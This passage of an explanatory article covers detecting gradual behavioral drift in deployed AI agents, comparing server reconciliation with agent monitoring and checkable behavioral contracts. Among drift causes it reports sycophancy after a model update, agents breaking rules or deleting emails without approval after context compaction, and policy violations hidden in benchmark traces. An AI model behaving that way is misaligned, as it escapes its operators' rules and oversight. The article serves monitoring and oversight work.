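# Detecting gradual behavioral drift in deployed AI agents against a declared baseline

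## Desired state and reconciliation, from servers to agents

An AI agent consists of a language model that carries out multi-step tasks by calling tools, along with its instructions, permissions and memory. Companies use agents to answer customers, change software and issue payments, often after a trial in which people review and approve the agent's behavior. Behavioral drift is a lasting change in that behavior relative to a baseline, which consists of an approved specification and a reference sample. The specification is a written, versioned statement of what the agent must, may and must not do. The reference sample is behavior recorded during a period that people reviewed and accepted.

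Gradual drift is hard to catch because each week looks much like the week before. If an agent hands slightly fewer cases to human staff every week, the total change can grow large before anyone compares the current handoff rate with the rate when the agent was approved.

Servers also drift from their approved state, and this has been a known problem since the early 1990s. Operators deal with it by writing down the state they want, repeatedly comparing the running system with it, and correcting or reporting any difference. How far this approach applies to agents is an open question, because an agent's behavior is probabilistic and part of its specification is in ordinary language. This section starts with servers because the approach's assumptions are easy to see there.

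### Three copies declared, two running

Kubernetes is an open-source system for running programs across a group of machines, or cluster. An operator who wants three copies of a web service submits a short file that gives the program, its exact version and the number of copies. Kubernetes stores the result, which its documentation describes as a "record of intent". This record has a specification, which the operator fills in, and a status, which Kubernetes keeps up to date. If one copy crashes, the specification still lists three copies but the status shows two, so Kubernetes starts a replacement to bring the status back to three.

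The desired state is what the operator has declared the system should be, and the observed state is what measurement shows it to be. A reconciliation loop repeatedly compares the two and acts to remove any difference. Kubernetes' *Controllers* makes the standard comparison to a thermostat. Someone sets a temperature, and the device switches the heating on or off to bring the room closer to it.

When a copy disappears, the loop starts another without an order from the operator. It does the same whether the program crashed, the machine under it failed, or a colleague deleted the copy by mistake, because in each case one copy is missing.

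Kubernetes has many such loops, called controllers, each managing one aspect of the cluster. The designers preferred many simple controllers to one large one because controllers can fail too. Labels on the running copies prevent one controller from deleting what another has started. Small departures from the declaration are normal. According to the Kubernetes documentation, a busy cluster may never reach a stable state, and this does not matter as long as the controllers keep running and can make useful changes.

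Terraform, HashiCorp's tool for declaring cloud resources such as virtual machines and networks, lets operators review changes before making them. According to HashiCorp's *terraform plan command*, the plan step reads the current state of the existing objects, compares the declared configuration with it and proposes changes without carrying them out. With one option switched on, the command returns 0 for no difference, 2 for a difference and 1 for an error, which is enough to build a drift alarm that never changes the system. HashiCorp also warns that a plan can become outdated if someone else changes the system before the plan is applied, so the operator should check again first.

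Terraform also has a "refresh-only" mode for deliberate changes, such as an emergency fix during an outage. This mode updates Terraform's record of what exists without changing the infrastructure. It doesn't change the declaration either, so the next ordinary plan will propose undoing the fix unless the operator also edits the declaration. An operator who finds a difference has to decide whether to correct the system or revise the declaration, because the comparison alone can't establish which is right.

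Terraform also cannot detect drift in anything it does not manage. HashiCorp's *Detecting and Managing Drift with Terraform* gives the example of software that someone installs inside a virtual machine, which changes the machine's contents even though the machine still matches its declaration.

### Keeping the declaration under version control

A declaration is only as good as its record of changes. GitOps, a term that Alexis Richardson coined in the late 2010s, is the practice of keeping declarations in a version-control system such as Git and letting software bring the running system into line with them. In 2021 an industry working group published four principles for it under the name OpenGitOps:

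1. The operator expresses the desired state declaratively, as a result and not as a list of steps.
2. The store that holds it preserves every version and lets nobody alter an old one.
3. Software fetches the declarations automatically.
4. Software continuously observes the actual state and tries to apply the desired one.

The principles call this software "agents", in an older sense of the word that covers any background program. No language model is involved.

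*OpenGitOps 1.0 is finally here and why you should care* (Garfield and Rigby, 2021), which announced the principles, gives an example of how teams fall short of the second one. A declaration that specifies the "latest" version of a program can be stored in Git, but it is not versioned in the required sense, because the program it refers to changes while the text stays the same, leaving no earlier state to roll back to. Garfield and Rigby also distinguish two reasons why desired and actual state can differ. Someone may have changed the declaration, which is normal operation, or the running system may have changed, which is drift. A complete version history lets an operator tell which happened.

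The *GitOps Glossary v1.0.0* defines desired state as all the configuration data sufficient to recreate the system so that its instances behave indistinguishably. This definition depends on the same configuration producing the same behavior. That is close enough to true for a web server, but it fails for a language model even within a single afternoon, since the same agent with the same settings can answer the same request in different ways.

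### Convergence, and an objection to it

The idea of declaring a result is older than Kubernetes. Mark Burgess introduced CFEngine at Oslo in 1993, when administrators mostly maintained machines with scripts that listed the steps to run. Burgess wrote in *Cfengine some facts* that he aimed to document the desired state and not the algorithm for changing it. In *Computer Immunology* (1998), he explained that the administrator states what a system should look like, and CFEngine "becomes inert" once the system matches that description.

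Burgess named this property convergence, and it has an exact form. Let *q* be any state of the machine, *q*₀ the state that the policy calls for, and *Ô* a maintenance operation. Burgess (2005), in *A Tiny Overview of Cfengine*, requires that

*Ôq* = *q*₀ and *Ôq*₀ = *q*₀.

The first equation means that the operation brings the machine to the desired state from any starting state. The second means that it changes nothing once the machine is there. Together they are stricter than idempotence, which requires only that doing something twice has the same effect as doing it once (*Ô*² = *Ô*). For example, deleting a file is idempotent, but it is not convergent if the policy requires the file to exist.

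Steve Traugott came to doubt that a set of rules can reach the right state from every starting point. He had built a rival tool, ISconf, which began in 1994 as a quick way to manage 300 machines. *Why Order Matters* (Traugott and Brown, 2002) sorts all system management into three conditions. In a divergent infrastructure, the machines drift away from any baseline. In a convergent one, they move toward a baseline that describes only part of each machine, perhaps a few hundred files. In a congruent one, they comply completely with a full description.

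Traugott and Brown argue against relying on convergence because the maintenance tool runs on the machine it is changing, so a change can alter the tool or something a later change depends on. Files that the tool doesn't manage also differ between machines, so a rule that works on one machine may fail on another. They conclude that no language appears able to fully describe the managed contents of a disk while ignoring order and history, short of listing the entire contents. They propose recording every change in a journal, from the first installation onward, and replaying the changes on each machine in the order in which they were tested. Testing every possible order is impractical, since eight changes at an hour per test would take 4.6 years.

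They offer all this as hypotheses, without mathematical proof. They concede that convergent tools are far less burdensome than divergence and repair damage better than a pure journal can.

Burgess replies that orthogonal operations can be applied in any order without affecting the final state. If they are also convergent, they always reach the correct configuration eventually, even if an interruption means that they need several runs. Traugott and Brown accept that orthogonal changes need no fixed order, but they deny that anyone can establish in advance, with little effort, that two changes are orthogonal. Their remaining disagreement with Burgess is about how often real changes interfere with each other, which neither paper measures.

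Later tools have reduced the problem by replacing components that older tools would have repaired. When a copy of a service fails, Kubernetes starts a new one from the same template and discards whatever had accumulated inside the old copy. This reduces the possible starting states to a manageable number.

Traugott and Brown's reason for defining compliance by disk contents bears on agents more directly than the quarrel over order. An administrator can describe a disk's contents completely because the disk is finite, but nobody can describe or test all of a complex machine's behavior, because its behavior over all possible inputs is effectively infinite. Traugott and Brown judged that a tool that tests only behavior will be "convergent at best".

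Burgess made a similar distinction in CFEngine. The administrator sets some properties, such as file permissions, and software can repair any deviation from the chosen values. Other properties, such as the number of users logged in or the rate of web requests, depend on the environment. They fluctuate around averages that may be stable, and normally nobody can "correct" them. CFEngine monitored these with a separate statistical program, which learned what was usual from roughly the past two months and gave older data less weight. A persistent change became the new normal within a few weeks. This is sensible for web traffic but would be a serious flaw in a monitor for gradual drift, because the standard of comparison would move along with the agent.

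### The parts of an agent, and a refund agent to follow

In a hypothetical example, a retailer runs an agent that handles 1,000 refund conversations a day. Its approved specification requires it to look up the order before issuing any refund and to get human approval for any refund above $100. During the approved trial, the agent escalated 10% of cases to staff, which the retailer found acceptable. The reference sample consists of the traces from that trial, which are ordered records of the agent's inputs, tool calls, results and outputs.

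The agent has six parts, and the retailer can declare some of them in advance much more fully than others.

| Part | In the refund agent | Can the retailer declare it in advance? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model | A language model from an outside provider | Yes, if the provider offers fixed versions |
| Instructions | The text that sets out the job and the refund policy | Yes, word for word |
| Tools | Order lookup, refund, escalation to staff | Yes |
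| Permissions | Refunds up to $100 without approval | Yes |
| Memory | Notes on returning customers | Only the starting contents and the rules for adding to them |
| Context | Everything the model receives when it chooses an action: instructions, conversation history, retrieved documents, memory | Only the rules for assembling it |

*Focus area 5*, guidance from Amazon Web Services, gives much the same list, with prompts, memory, tools and training context shaping an agent's behavior alongside its code.

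Configuration drift is a difference between the approved and running settings, such as a changed prompt, tool or permission. AWS's *AGENTOPS02-BP02 Implement configuration drift detection and remediation* gives examples that any server administrator would recognize: a manual tweak in one environment, a safety setting changed during an incident, and an experimental override that was never reverted. This is vendor advice, not a study, but the examples are plausible, and the server method fits them well. Since the approved and running prompts are both text, a program can compare them.

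Configuration drift can occur without behavioral drift. If someone rewords the refund agent's greeting, the agent may go on treating customers exactly as before. Escalations can also gradually fall from 10% to 6% while every declared setting matches its approved value, perhaps because notes have accumulated in the agent's memory or because customers now bring different problems. The cause matters here, unlike with the missing copy of the web service, because 6% may be the right rate if customers have started to bring simpler cases.

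### What the server method takes for granted

Reconciliation works for servers because four conditions hold, at least approximately. An agent's behavior strains every one of them.

1. The operator can read the state exactly, as when Kubernetes counts running copies. An agent's tendency to escalate shows itself only through a sample of conversations, so the retailer has an estimate of it and never a reading.
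2. Equality is well defined: two copies are not three. Two samples from an unchanged agent will differ by chance, and two careful people may disagree about whether a given conversation satisfies a sentence of the specification.
3. The operator knows which action removes the difference. No setting holds an agent's escalation rate, and an edit to the instructions that raises it may change other behavior as well.
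4. Repeating the action is harmless, which is what Burgess's second equation guarantees. A second edit to an agent's instructions acts on a text that the first has already altered, and a refund that has gone out stays out.

At a true escalation rate of 10%, the refund agent escalates 100 conversations on an average day. If the conversations are independent, chance alone gives the daily count a standard deviation of about 9.5. A loop that treated any count other than 100 as a difference, the way Kubernetes treats two copies as different from three, would find something to correct on about 24 days out of 25, even though nothing was wrong.

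The retailer could add a tolerance and accept any count from 80 to 120. An unchanged agent would then stay inside the band on about 97% of days, leaving roughly one false alarm (an alert when nothing relevant has changed) a month. But if the true rate slipped to 9%, the count would still fall inside the band on nearly nine days out of ten, and the days outside it would look just like false alarms. Widening the band lengthens the detection delay, which is the time between the start of drift and the alert, while narrowing it causes more false alarms.

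## How an agent's behavior changes after approval

At least seven kinds of causes can change an agent's behavior after approval. They act at different speeds and leave evidence in different places. Some declines that look gradual are several sudden changes combined.

### A model that its provider changes

The retailer rents its model from an outside provider, which can change the model's behavior by training a new version or altering the systems that run an existing one.

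An update to GPT-4o, a model OpenAI offered in ChatGPT, is a well-documented case of a new version changing a model's behavior. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update, released on April 24 and 25, 2025, led the model to flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. OpenAI suspects that this resulted from a combination of training changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

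The change was sudden, and OpenAI noticed it within days from early usage and user feedback. The problem was clear by Sunday, April 27, and the company began restoring the previous version on Monday. Tests before release and a trial with a small number of users had looked good, although some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI had not announced the update because it expected the effect to be subtle. If an operator's agent ran on a model updated this way, its behavior would change suddenly even though none of the operator's own files had changed.

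Habits can also build up over several versions. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins and gremlins in metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, which did not look especially alarming at the time, and it rose further with later models. When user complaints that the model was overfamiliar led to a check, a safety researcher who had noticed these mentions asked colleagues to include them. OpenAI eventually traced the habit to a training reward meant for an optional "Nerdy" personality, and found that it had spread to answers without that personality. An operator who compared each version only with the previous one could have accepted every increase.

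An agent's behavior can change even when its operator stays on a fixed model version, because faults can occur in the systems that serve the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, from September 2025, describes bugs that made its Claude models give worse answers although nobody had retrained them. From August 5, one bug sent 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers configured for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine load-balancing change raised that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour on August 31. Two more bugs appeared in late August, one of which occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

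Each bug began suddenly, but together they looked like random, inconsistent degradation. Users started reporting worse answers in early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the normal variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its own evaluations had missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A user whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have follow-up requests sent there too, so some users were affected much more than the average suggests. An operator can detect a fault like this only from the agent's behavior, for instance by comparing its answers to the same test questions each week.

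### Edited prompts and settings

An edited prompt takes effect at once, and if the operator keeps prompts under version control, the edit has a date and an author. That makes this the easiest cause to find, but several edits can still be hard to untangle. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traces a month of complaints about its coding agent, Claude Code, to three changes:

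- On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, to shorten long waits. It reversed this on April 7 after users objected.
- On March 26, it shipped a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once from sessions that had been idle for an hour. A bug repeated the deletion at every later turn, so the agent kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its actions. Anthropic fixed the bug on April 10.
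- On April 16, it added an instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no harm. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation, and Anthropic removed the instruction on April 20.

Because the changes reached different users at different times, together they looked like a broad decline. Users noticed the decline first, and Anthropic's evaluations did not initially reproduce it.

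Comparing configurations would have revealed the first and third changes immediately, but not that they were harmful, because Anthropic had made both deliberately after testing them. The second is harder to classify because the code change was on record, but the damage was in the context, which was missing reasoning it should have contained. All three changes were inside Anthropic's product, so a customer's own configuration might have shown none of them.

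### Tools whose results change meaning

Suppose the refund agent's order lookup returns a field called "amount", which has always included shipping. The team that runs the order database then changes the field to exclude shipping. A $104 order with $8 of shipping now appears as $96, and the agent refunds it without asking anyone. The field's name and type are unchanged, and the agent is still following its instructions. The retailer would see escalations drop from a particular date, with no matching edit to the agent.

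Research on changing tools has mostly studied the reverse case. *Robust Function Calling for LLM Agents Under Interface Drift* (2026) studies tools whose descriptions, parameter names or neighboring tools change while their meaning stays fixed. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) tests agents on successive versions of 123 tool servers, in which the tools, their parameters and their descriptions change. These changes matter, but a call with an outdated parameter name usually fails with an error that someone can find in a log.

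A change of meaning produces no error, and agents are poor at catching it. *Accepted but Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which Kraishan introduced faults into tools. The agents flagged plausible wrong values far less often than explicit errors.

### Accumulated memory

Of all the causes, memory best fits the idea of gradual drift. The refund agent adds a few notes on returning customers each day, and each note slightly changes what it will read in a later conversation. If it records that a customer "accepted store credit, no escalation needed", it may handle that customer's next complaint the same way and then write another note like the first. The retailer would see the escalation rate change gradually and the store of notes grow, but would find no single date on which the agent's behavior changed.

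There is little evidence on how strong this effect is. In its account of GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that users' stored memories had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) treats it as an open question whether stale or expanded memories change an agent's behavior or break its compliance with policy. It also points to an untested case in which a tool changes but the agent's memory still describes the old version.

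### Long conversations

An agent can also move away from its instructions during a single conversation, as the text that it has to take into account grows. A common assumption is that this gets steadily worse. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, tested it by comparing three open models with a reference model, GPT-4.1, at each turn. They measured

*D*ₜ = KL(*q*ₜ ‖ *p*ₜ),

where *q*ₜ and *p*ₜ are the probabilities that the tested model and the reference model give to the possible next words at turn *t*. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they separate.

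The divergence did not keep growing. In simulated shopping and airline conversations it stayed within a fairly narrow band. Reminders of the goal at the fourth and seventh turns lowered its average by 6% to 12%. Dongre and colleagues interpret this as an equilibrium, with some force pulling the model back whenever it strays. To test for such a force, they fitted the change from one turn to the next in a separate writing task:

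*D*ₜ₊₁ − *D*ₜ = *a* + *bD*ₜ + noise.

A negative *b* means that a high divergence tends to fall at the next turn, and the level at which it settles is −*a*/*b*. Without reminders, *b* was −0.96, −1.05 and −1.43 for the three models in the fit. Pure noise would give almost the same result, because if *D* varies randomly around a fixed average μ, the expected change from any value is μ − *D*ₜ, which makes *b* equal to −1 without any restoring force. The fits therefore support the finding that divergence did not build up over eight turns, but they provide little evidence of why. Reminders also had a less uniform effect in this task, since the estimated level rose slightly for the largest open model.

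These experiments differ from real deployment because the models were small or old, the conversations were short, and in the shopping and airline tests the models played the customers. There is also some contrary evidence. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) cites work by Gamage in which agents increasingly broke rules that prohibited an action as conversations grew longer, but kept following rules that required one.

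Drift within a conversation has a limited effect on the refund agent because each new customer starts a new conversation. Such drift can lower the escalation rate over several weeks only if conversations are getting longer or if something carries over from one to the next. It would appear in the traces as a difference between early and late turns.

### Compaction

Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary when a session nears the limit of what the model can read. The surrounding software typically asks the model to summarize its work, discards the history and continues from the summary. Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI mostly work like this, according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). Compaction can remove an instruction between one step and the next, although nobody has edited anything. Even an instruction that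 survives may lose force, since the summary is a new text that can alter how cautious the agent should be, as *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026) points out.

Chen measured how often agents break a rule after compaction. Each test session began with a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. A series of harmless tasks followed, and then a request that the agent could fulfill only by breaking the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call for the forbidden effect, so no model had to judge the outcome. The main experiment covered seven models and nine tasks, with 1,323 sessions across all conditions.

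No agent broke the rule while its full history was in context. After a single compaction of that history, agents broke the rule in 30% of sessions, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi-K2.5. Agents given no rule took the forbidden action 47% of the time, so one compaction removed more than half of the rule's effect.

Chen presents strong evidence that the missing rule causes the violations. The violation rate was 0% in sessions where the summary kept the rule and 38% where it dropped the rule. GLM-5.1 followed the rule throughout an uncompacted context of 5,900 tokens (the word fragments that models read), so length alone did not explain the difference. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed the rule from a summary, and stopped once Chen put it back. The choice of summarizer also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke company-specific rules in 7% of sessions with its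 own summaries and 53% with DeepSeek's. Switching to a cheaper model for summaries may therefore change how well an agent follows rules, even if its main model stays the same.

Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules that a model could not guess, such as a required region for deployments, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as protecting customers' personal data, which models tend to respect anyway. Violations of one company rule, a $100 limit on purchases without approval much like the refund agent's, rose by 43 points.

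How much a rule decays depends heavily on where the operator puts it. A rule in the system message, a block of instructions that many agent frameworks preserve during compaction, did not decay. The same rule decayed by 50 points in a user's instruction, 45 in a memory entry, and 33 in a tool's output. The refund agent's $100 limit is therefore probably safe if it is in the system message, but a supervisor's mid-session note to hold all refunds on a recalled product could decay.

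Chen made compaction deliberately severe, so the 30% figure is not an estimate for ordinary use. Across the tested models, violations were at 7% with summaries of up to 300 words and reached 28% when Chen cut the limit to 15 words. Repeated compaction also increased violations, which reached 78% after four rounds.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from a real incident in which an agent deleted a Meta researcher's email despite orders to confirm before acting. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, it deleted nothing before compaction. Afterward, a message such as "continue" led it to delete emails without approval in 30 sessions. The instruction survived in only 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions in which the instruction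 was lost (37%, close to Chen's 38%) and in 2 of the 25 in which it survived (8%), so keeping the instruction did not always prevent unapproved deletions. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13.

In a larger test, Wang and colleagues placed 15 instructions in long chats, tool-use sessions and research sessions of about 100,000 tokens, and checked whether they survived summarization. On average, 17% did. No summarizer kept more than 28.6% of the 126 instructions that already appeared in real software issues. These rates are probably worse than a typical operator would see, because most of the summarizers were small open models and each chat history joined about 128 separate conversations on similar topics rather than one continuous session.

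Results from real sessions are milder. Salle and colleagues examined 269 user instructions from 44 sessions with coding agents and found that 81% survived the next compaction. Only 6% of instructions about what to build were lost, compared with 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. An approved specification contains many instructions of the last two kinds.

Loss also accumulates, because each summary draws on the last one. In a programming benchmark with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found about one rule missing after the first compaction and two after the tenth. Models differed widely, with Claude Opus 4.6 dropping an average of 0.5 rules per summary and GPT-5.3-Codex dropping 2.7. More frequent compaction barely changed the task scores of the two models with the largest context windows, so an operator who tracks only task success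 could miss the loss. The cheating that occurred began before the first compaction, so the lost rules did not explain it.

### A changing mix of users

An agent's overall behavior may change because its mix of cases changes, even if it treats each kind of case exactly as it did during the trial. Suppose it escalates 5% of simple requests and 30% of disputes. If disputes make up 20% of its work, it escalates 10% of cases overall. If better packaging reduces disputes to 4% of its work, its overall escalation rate falls to 6%.

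A change in the mix of cases can also hide drift. Suppose disputes double to 40% of cases while the share of disputes that the agent escalates falls to 17.5%. The overall escalation rate is still 10%, because disputes contribute 7 percentage points and the other 60% of cases, escalated at a rate of 5%, contribute 3. To notice the drift, the retailer would need to compare escalation rates for each kind of case.

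A small share of an agent's responses can account for most instances of a behavior. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", about 78 times as many per response as everywhere else. If its share of responses had doubled to 5%, total mentions would have risen by about two thirds with no change in the model. The mix of uses usually shifts over months. For example, OpenAI said in 2025 that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier.

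### Influence from other agents

If another agent sorts incoming complaints before they reach the refund agent, a change in the sorting alters the refund agent's work, just as a change in its customers would. The sorting agent's messages also become part of the refund agent's context. These effects can be sudden or gradual, and every program may appear healthy. Hafez, Nazeri and Wei (2026), in *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops*, describe how information can go missing or reach the wrong place while each component reports success. They propose ways to measure the connection between successive messages but have not yet tested whether these detect actual faults.

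*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) simulated 847 workflows run by groups of agents in business automation, finance and compliance, some covering the equivalent of 18 months. Task success was 87.3% in stable systems and 50.6% in drifted ones, a relative fall of 42%. These figures are projections from the simulation's assumptions, not observations of deployed agents.

The comparison is also partly circular. Rath sorted systems into stable and drifted using an index that includes how often humans have to intervene, so the finding that drifted systems needed three times as many interventions follows in part from that choice. In the simulation, drift sped up over time, whereas Dongre and colleagues saw it level off. One result is simulated and the other covers only short conversations, so an operator can't tell from either what to expect from a group of agents after six months.

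### Where each cause leaves a trace

| Cause | Usual pace | Trace in the operator's configuration | Other evidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model version | Sudden, though habits can build over versions | Yes, if the operator chooses the version; no, if the provider replaces it under the same name | Changed answers to the same test tasks |
| Fault in the provider's machinery | Sudden, often for only some requests | No | Behavior only |
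| Edited prompt or setting | Sudden | Yes | Behavior from the date of the edit |
| Tool result with a new meaning | Sudden | Only if the operator records the tool's version | Tool results in the traces |
| Accumulated memory | Gradual | No | Contents of the memory |
| Long conversation | Over several turns, then resets | No | Late turns compared with early ones |
| Compaction | Sudden, within a session | Only the summarizer and its settings | Text of the summary |
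| Mix of users | Usually gradual | No | Customers' requests |
| Other agents | Either | Only if the operator also manages those agents | Messages between agents |

Comparing configurations reliably catches the operator's own edits, and it catches new models and tools if someone has recorded their versions. Evidence of changes caused by memory, compaction, users and other agents is in the context, so an operator can investigate them only by saving both the model's inputs and its actions. A fault in the provider's systems leaves no evidence in either the configuration or the context. In all four of the providers' accounts, user complaints or feedback helped reveal the problem, and in three of them the company's own evaluations had shown no problem or failed to reproduce it.

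## Writing a specification that can be checked

The two parts of the refund agent's baseline can disagree, because the approved specification states what the agent should do, while the reference sample records what it happened to do while people were reviewing it. *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026) similarly distinguishes, for software projects, text that describes a system from text that prescribes how every change must behave.

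Suppose the refund agent issued 3% of its refunds during the trial without looking up the order. Those customers had all given correct details, so the amounts were right and the reviewers noticed nothing. The reference sample now includes this fault, so a program that compares new behavior only with the sample will treat skipped lookups as normal. If a later model always looks up the order, the program may report the improvement as drift.

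Recorded traces can contain many policy violations. Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, examined traces from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated airline, retail and telecom customers under written policies. All three policies forbid the agent from messaging the customer and calling a tool in the same turn. Claude 3.7 did this in 97–99% of the traces that the benchmark counted as successes. These traces still passed because the benchmark scores the final state of the database. A reference sample built from the successful traces would have made the violation look normal.

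A specification alone isn't enough either, because nobody writes down everything that matters. If no rule covers the length of replies and they shrink to a few words, only a comparison with the sample will show the change. The retailer needs both a specification and a sample, and it should check the sample against the specification before accepting the sample.

### What a rule has to state

*AgenTest* (Quan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines a rule by the conditions under which it applies, the event that triggers it, the behavior it requires or prohibits, and any exceptions. Its rules take a "Given–When–Then" form. A rule for the refund agent might read, "Given an order that this customer placed, when the agent issues a refund above $100, then a staff member has already approved the refund."

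Each term must also correspond to something a program can observe. Quan and colleagues discard a rule such as "all passengers must be eligible to travel" if neither the agent's instructions nor its data define eligibility, because no trace could show a violation.

Some important rules are not written in any document. In an example from Quan and colleagues, Alice asks an airline agent to add a bag to Bob's reservation. The agent adds it, charges Bob's credit card and reports success. The agent had instructions to identify the user, and the tool asked for a reservation number, but nothing required the user to own the reservation. Quan and colleagues use a language model to propose such rules from its general knowledge, and then test the agent against them. In about 60% of the runs in which an agent broke a rule, the final state showed no sign of it, so a specification has to cover the agent's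 steps as well as the result.

### Rules with a probability attached

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Agent Behavioral Contracts*, adapts design by contract, a software method in which each component states what it needs and what it promises. The contract for an agent is

*C* = (*P*, *I*ʰ, *I*ˢ, *G*ʰ, *G*ˢ, *R*),

where h marks hard rules, which the agent may never break, and s marks soft rules, which it may break briefly if it returns to compliance in time.

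- *P* contains preconditions, which must hold before the agent starts. The customer might have to be logged in.
- *I* contains invariants, which constrain the state of the session at every step. One might say that no other customer's personal data appears in it.
- *G* contains governance rules, which constrain actions, for example with a spending limit.
- *R* is the recovery mechanism, which assigns corrective actions to broken soft rules. Where it has none to offer, the system refers the problem to a person or a supervising program.

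Let *H*(*t*) be the share of hard rules that the agent satisfies at step *t*, and *S*(*t*) the share of soft rules. An agent satisfies the contract at level (*p*, δ, *k*) over a session of *T* steps if, given that the preconditions hold,

Pr[*H*(*t*) = 1 at every step] ≥ *p*, and

Pr[whenever *S*(*t*) < 1 − δ, *S*(*t*′) ≥ 1 − δ at some step *t*′ from *t* to *t* + *k*] ≥ *p*,

with *t*′ no later than the end of the session. In words, the agent has at least probability *p* of getting through a session without breaking any hard rule. It also has at least probability *p* of recovering within *k* steps every time its soft compliance falls too low, where δ is the share of soft rules it may break without this counting as too low.

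Bhardwaj allows for recovery because small failure rates add up over many steps. An agent that complies at 99% of steps, independently, has only a 37% chance of complying at all of 100 steps. If it recovers from 95% of its lapses in time, it has at least a 95% chance (1 − 100 × 0.01 × 0.05) of recovering from all of them in time. Recovery helps only with soft rules. To follow a hard rule at all 100 steps in 99% of sessions, the agent would have to comply at about 99.99% of steps.

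The independence assumption is also doubtful, since an agent that misunderstands a rule will probably misunderstand it again. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) tested a similar assumption across agents and found that it did not hold. When two copies of one model worked in sequence, both failed in 90% of the missions in which either did. A retailer that used a second copy of the refund agent's model to review refunds would therefore get less protection than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

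The (*p*, δ, *k*) condition allows a lot of drift. With *p* = 0.99 and 1,000 conversations a day, the refund agent could break a hard rule in ten of them and still satisfy its contract. With ten soft rules and δ = 0.1, it could break the same soft rule at every step, because *S*(*t*) would stay at 0.9 and never fall below 1 − δ. Even with δ = 0, a window of *k* = 3 lets it break a soft rule at three steps out of every four. An agent that always followed the rule during its trial could later break it most of the time without violating the contract. Bhardwaj's separate drift score might detect the change, but a retailer that cares how often the agent breaks a rule should put that rate in the specification.

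Bhardwaj's contracts are text files in which most rules name a field and a test to apply to it, such as a comparison or a pattern match. This format suits spending limits better than "professional tone", one of Bhardwaj's examples of a soft invariant, because something else must turn the agent's reply into a testable value before a rule can check its tone.

### Rules about the order of actions

ContrAgent, the system that Xiao and colleagues built, checks rules that span several actions. It treats a session as an ordered list of the agent's actions, mostly tool calls, and states rules in a temporal logic for finite sequences. G means "at every step from now on", F means "now or at some later step", X means "at the next step", and U means "until". The rule that a refund may come only after a policy check is

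(¬Call(refund) U Call(check)) ∨ G ¬Call(refund).

The agent must either make the check before it issues any refund or never issue one. A program that examined each call separately could not enforce this rule, because the same refund call might be acceptable at a different point in the sequence.

ContrAgent converts each formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the actions one at a time and tracks whether the agent can still satisfy the rule. The same checker can block a call before it runs or score a recorded trace afterward. It doesn't use a language model, so the same trace always gets the same verdict. This helps when looking for slow drift, because a change in the checker could otherwise be mistaken for a change in the agent.

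Some rules can only be settled at the end of a session. The rule that the agent must confirm every refund, for example, is written G(Call(refund) → F Call(confirm)). A missing confirmation is not a violation until the session ends, so ContrAgent reminds the agent of anything outstanding and gives its verdict then.

Each contract also pairs a guarantee from the agent with an assumption about its environment. In one example from Xiao and colleagues, the agent guarantees to stay within the authorized refund limit, on the assumption that a policy service supplies valid authorization data. If the service fails, the report shows a failed assumption, not a fault in the agent. The assumption has to be specific to be useful. An assumption that the refund agent's "amount" field contained a number would still have held when the field stopped including shipping.

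Translating a sentence into a formula takes care. The retailer could put the order lookup in place of the policy check in the first formula above, and the result would look like its rule that the agent must look up the order before any refund. But an agent could satisfy that formula by looking up one order and refunding another, and a single lookup would cover every later refund in the session. A closer translation is

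G(Call(refund) → Match(order, last lookup)),

which requires the order number in every refund call to match the order that the agent looked up most recently.

ContrAgent can also test whether any sequence of actions satisfies all the contracts at once, and list the smallest sets of conflicting rules. An approver could then resolve a contradiction before the agent encounters it.

The method can check only what the specification covers and the tool calls show. For τ²-bench, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that a program could decide from tool names, arguments and call order, and left out those that needed facts from the database. On a second benchmark, SOPBench, their contracts caught 75.1% of 5,435 recorded unsafe traces. Giving the checker perfect information about the most influential condition, whether the agent's main action had succeeded, raised this only to 75.4%. Xiao and colleagues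 conclude that nearly all the misses came from gaps in the contracts' coverage.

### Accepting more than one right answer

If a customer's parcel arrives damaged, the retailer might be equally happy with a refund, a replacement or an escalation to staff. Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, builds this into the contract, which has five parts:

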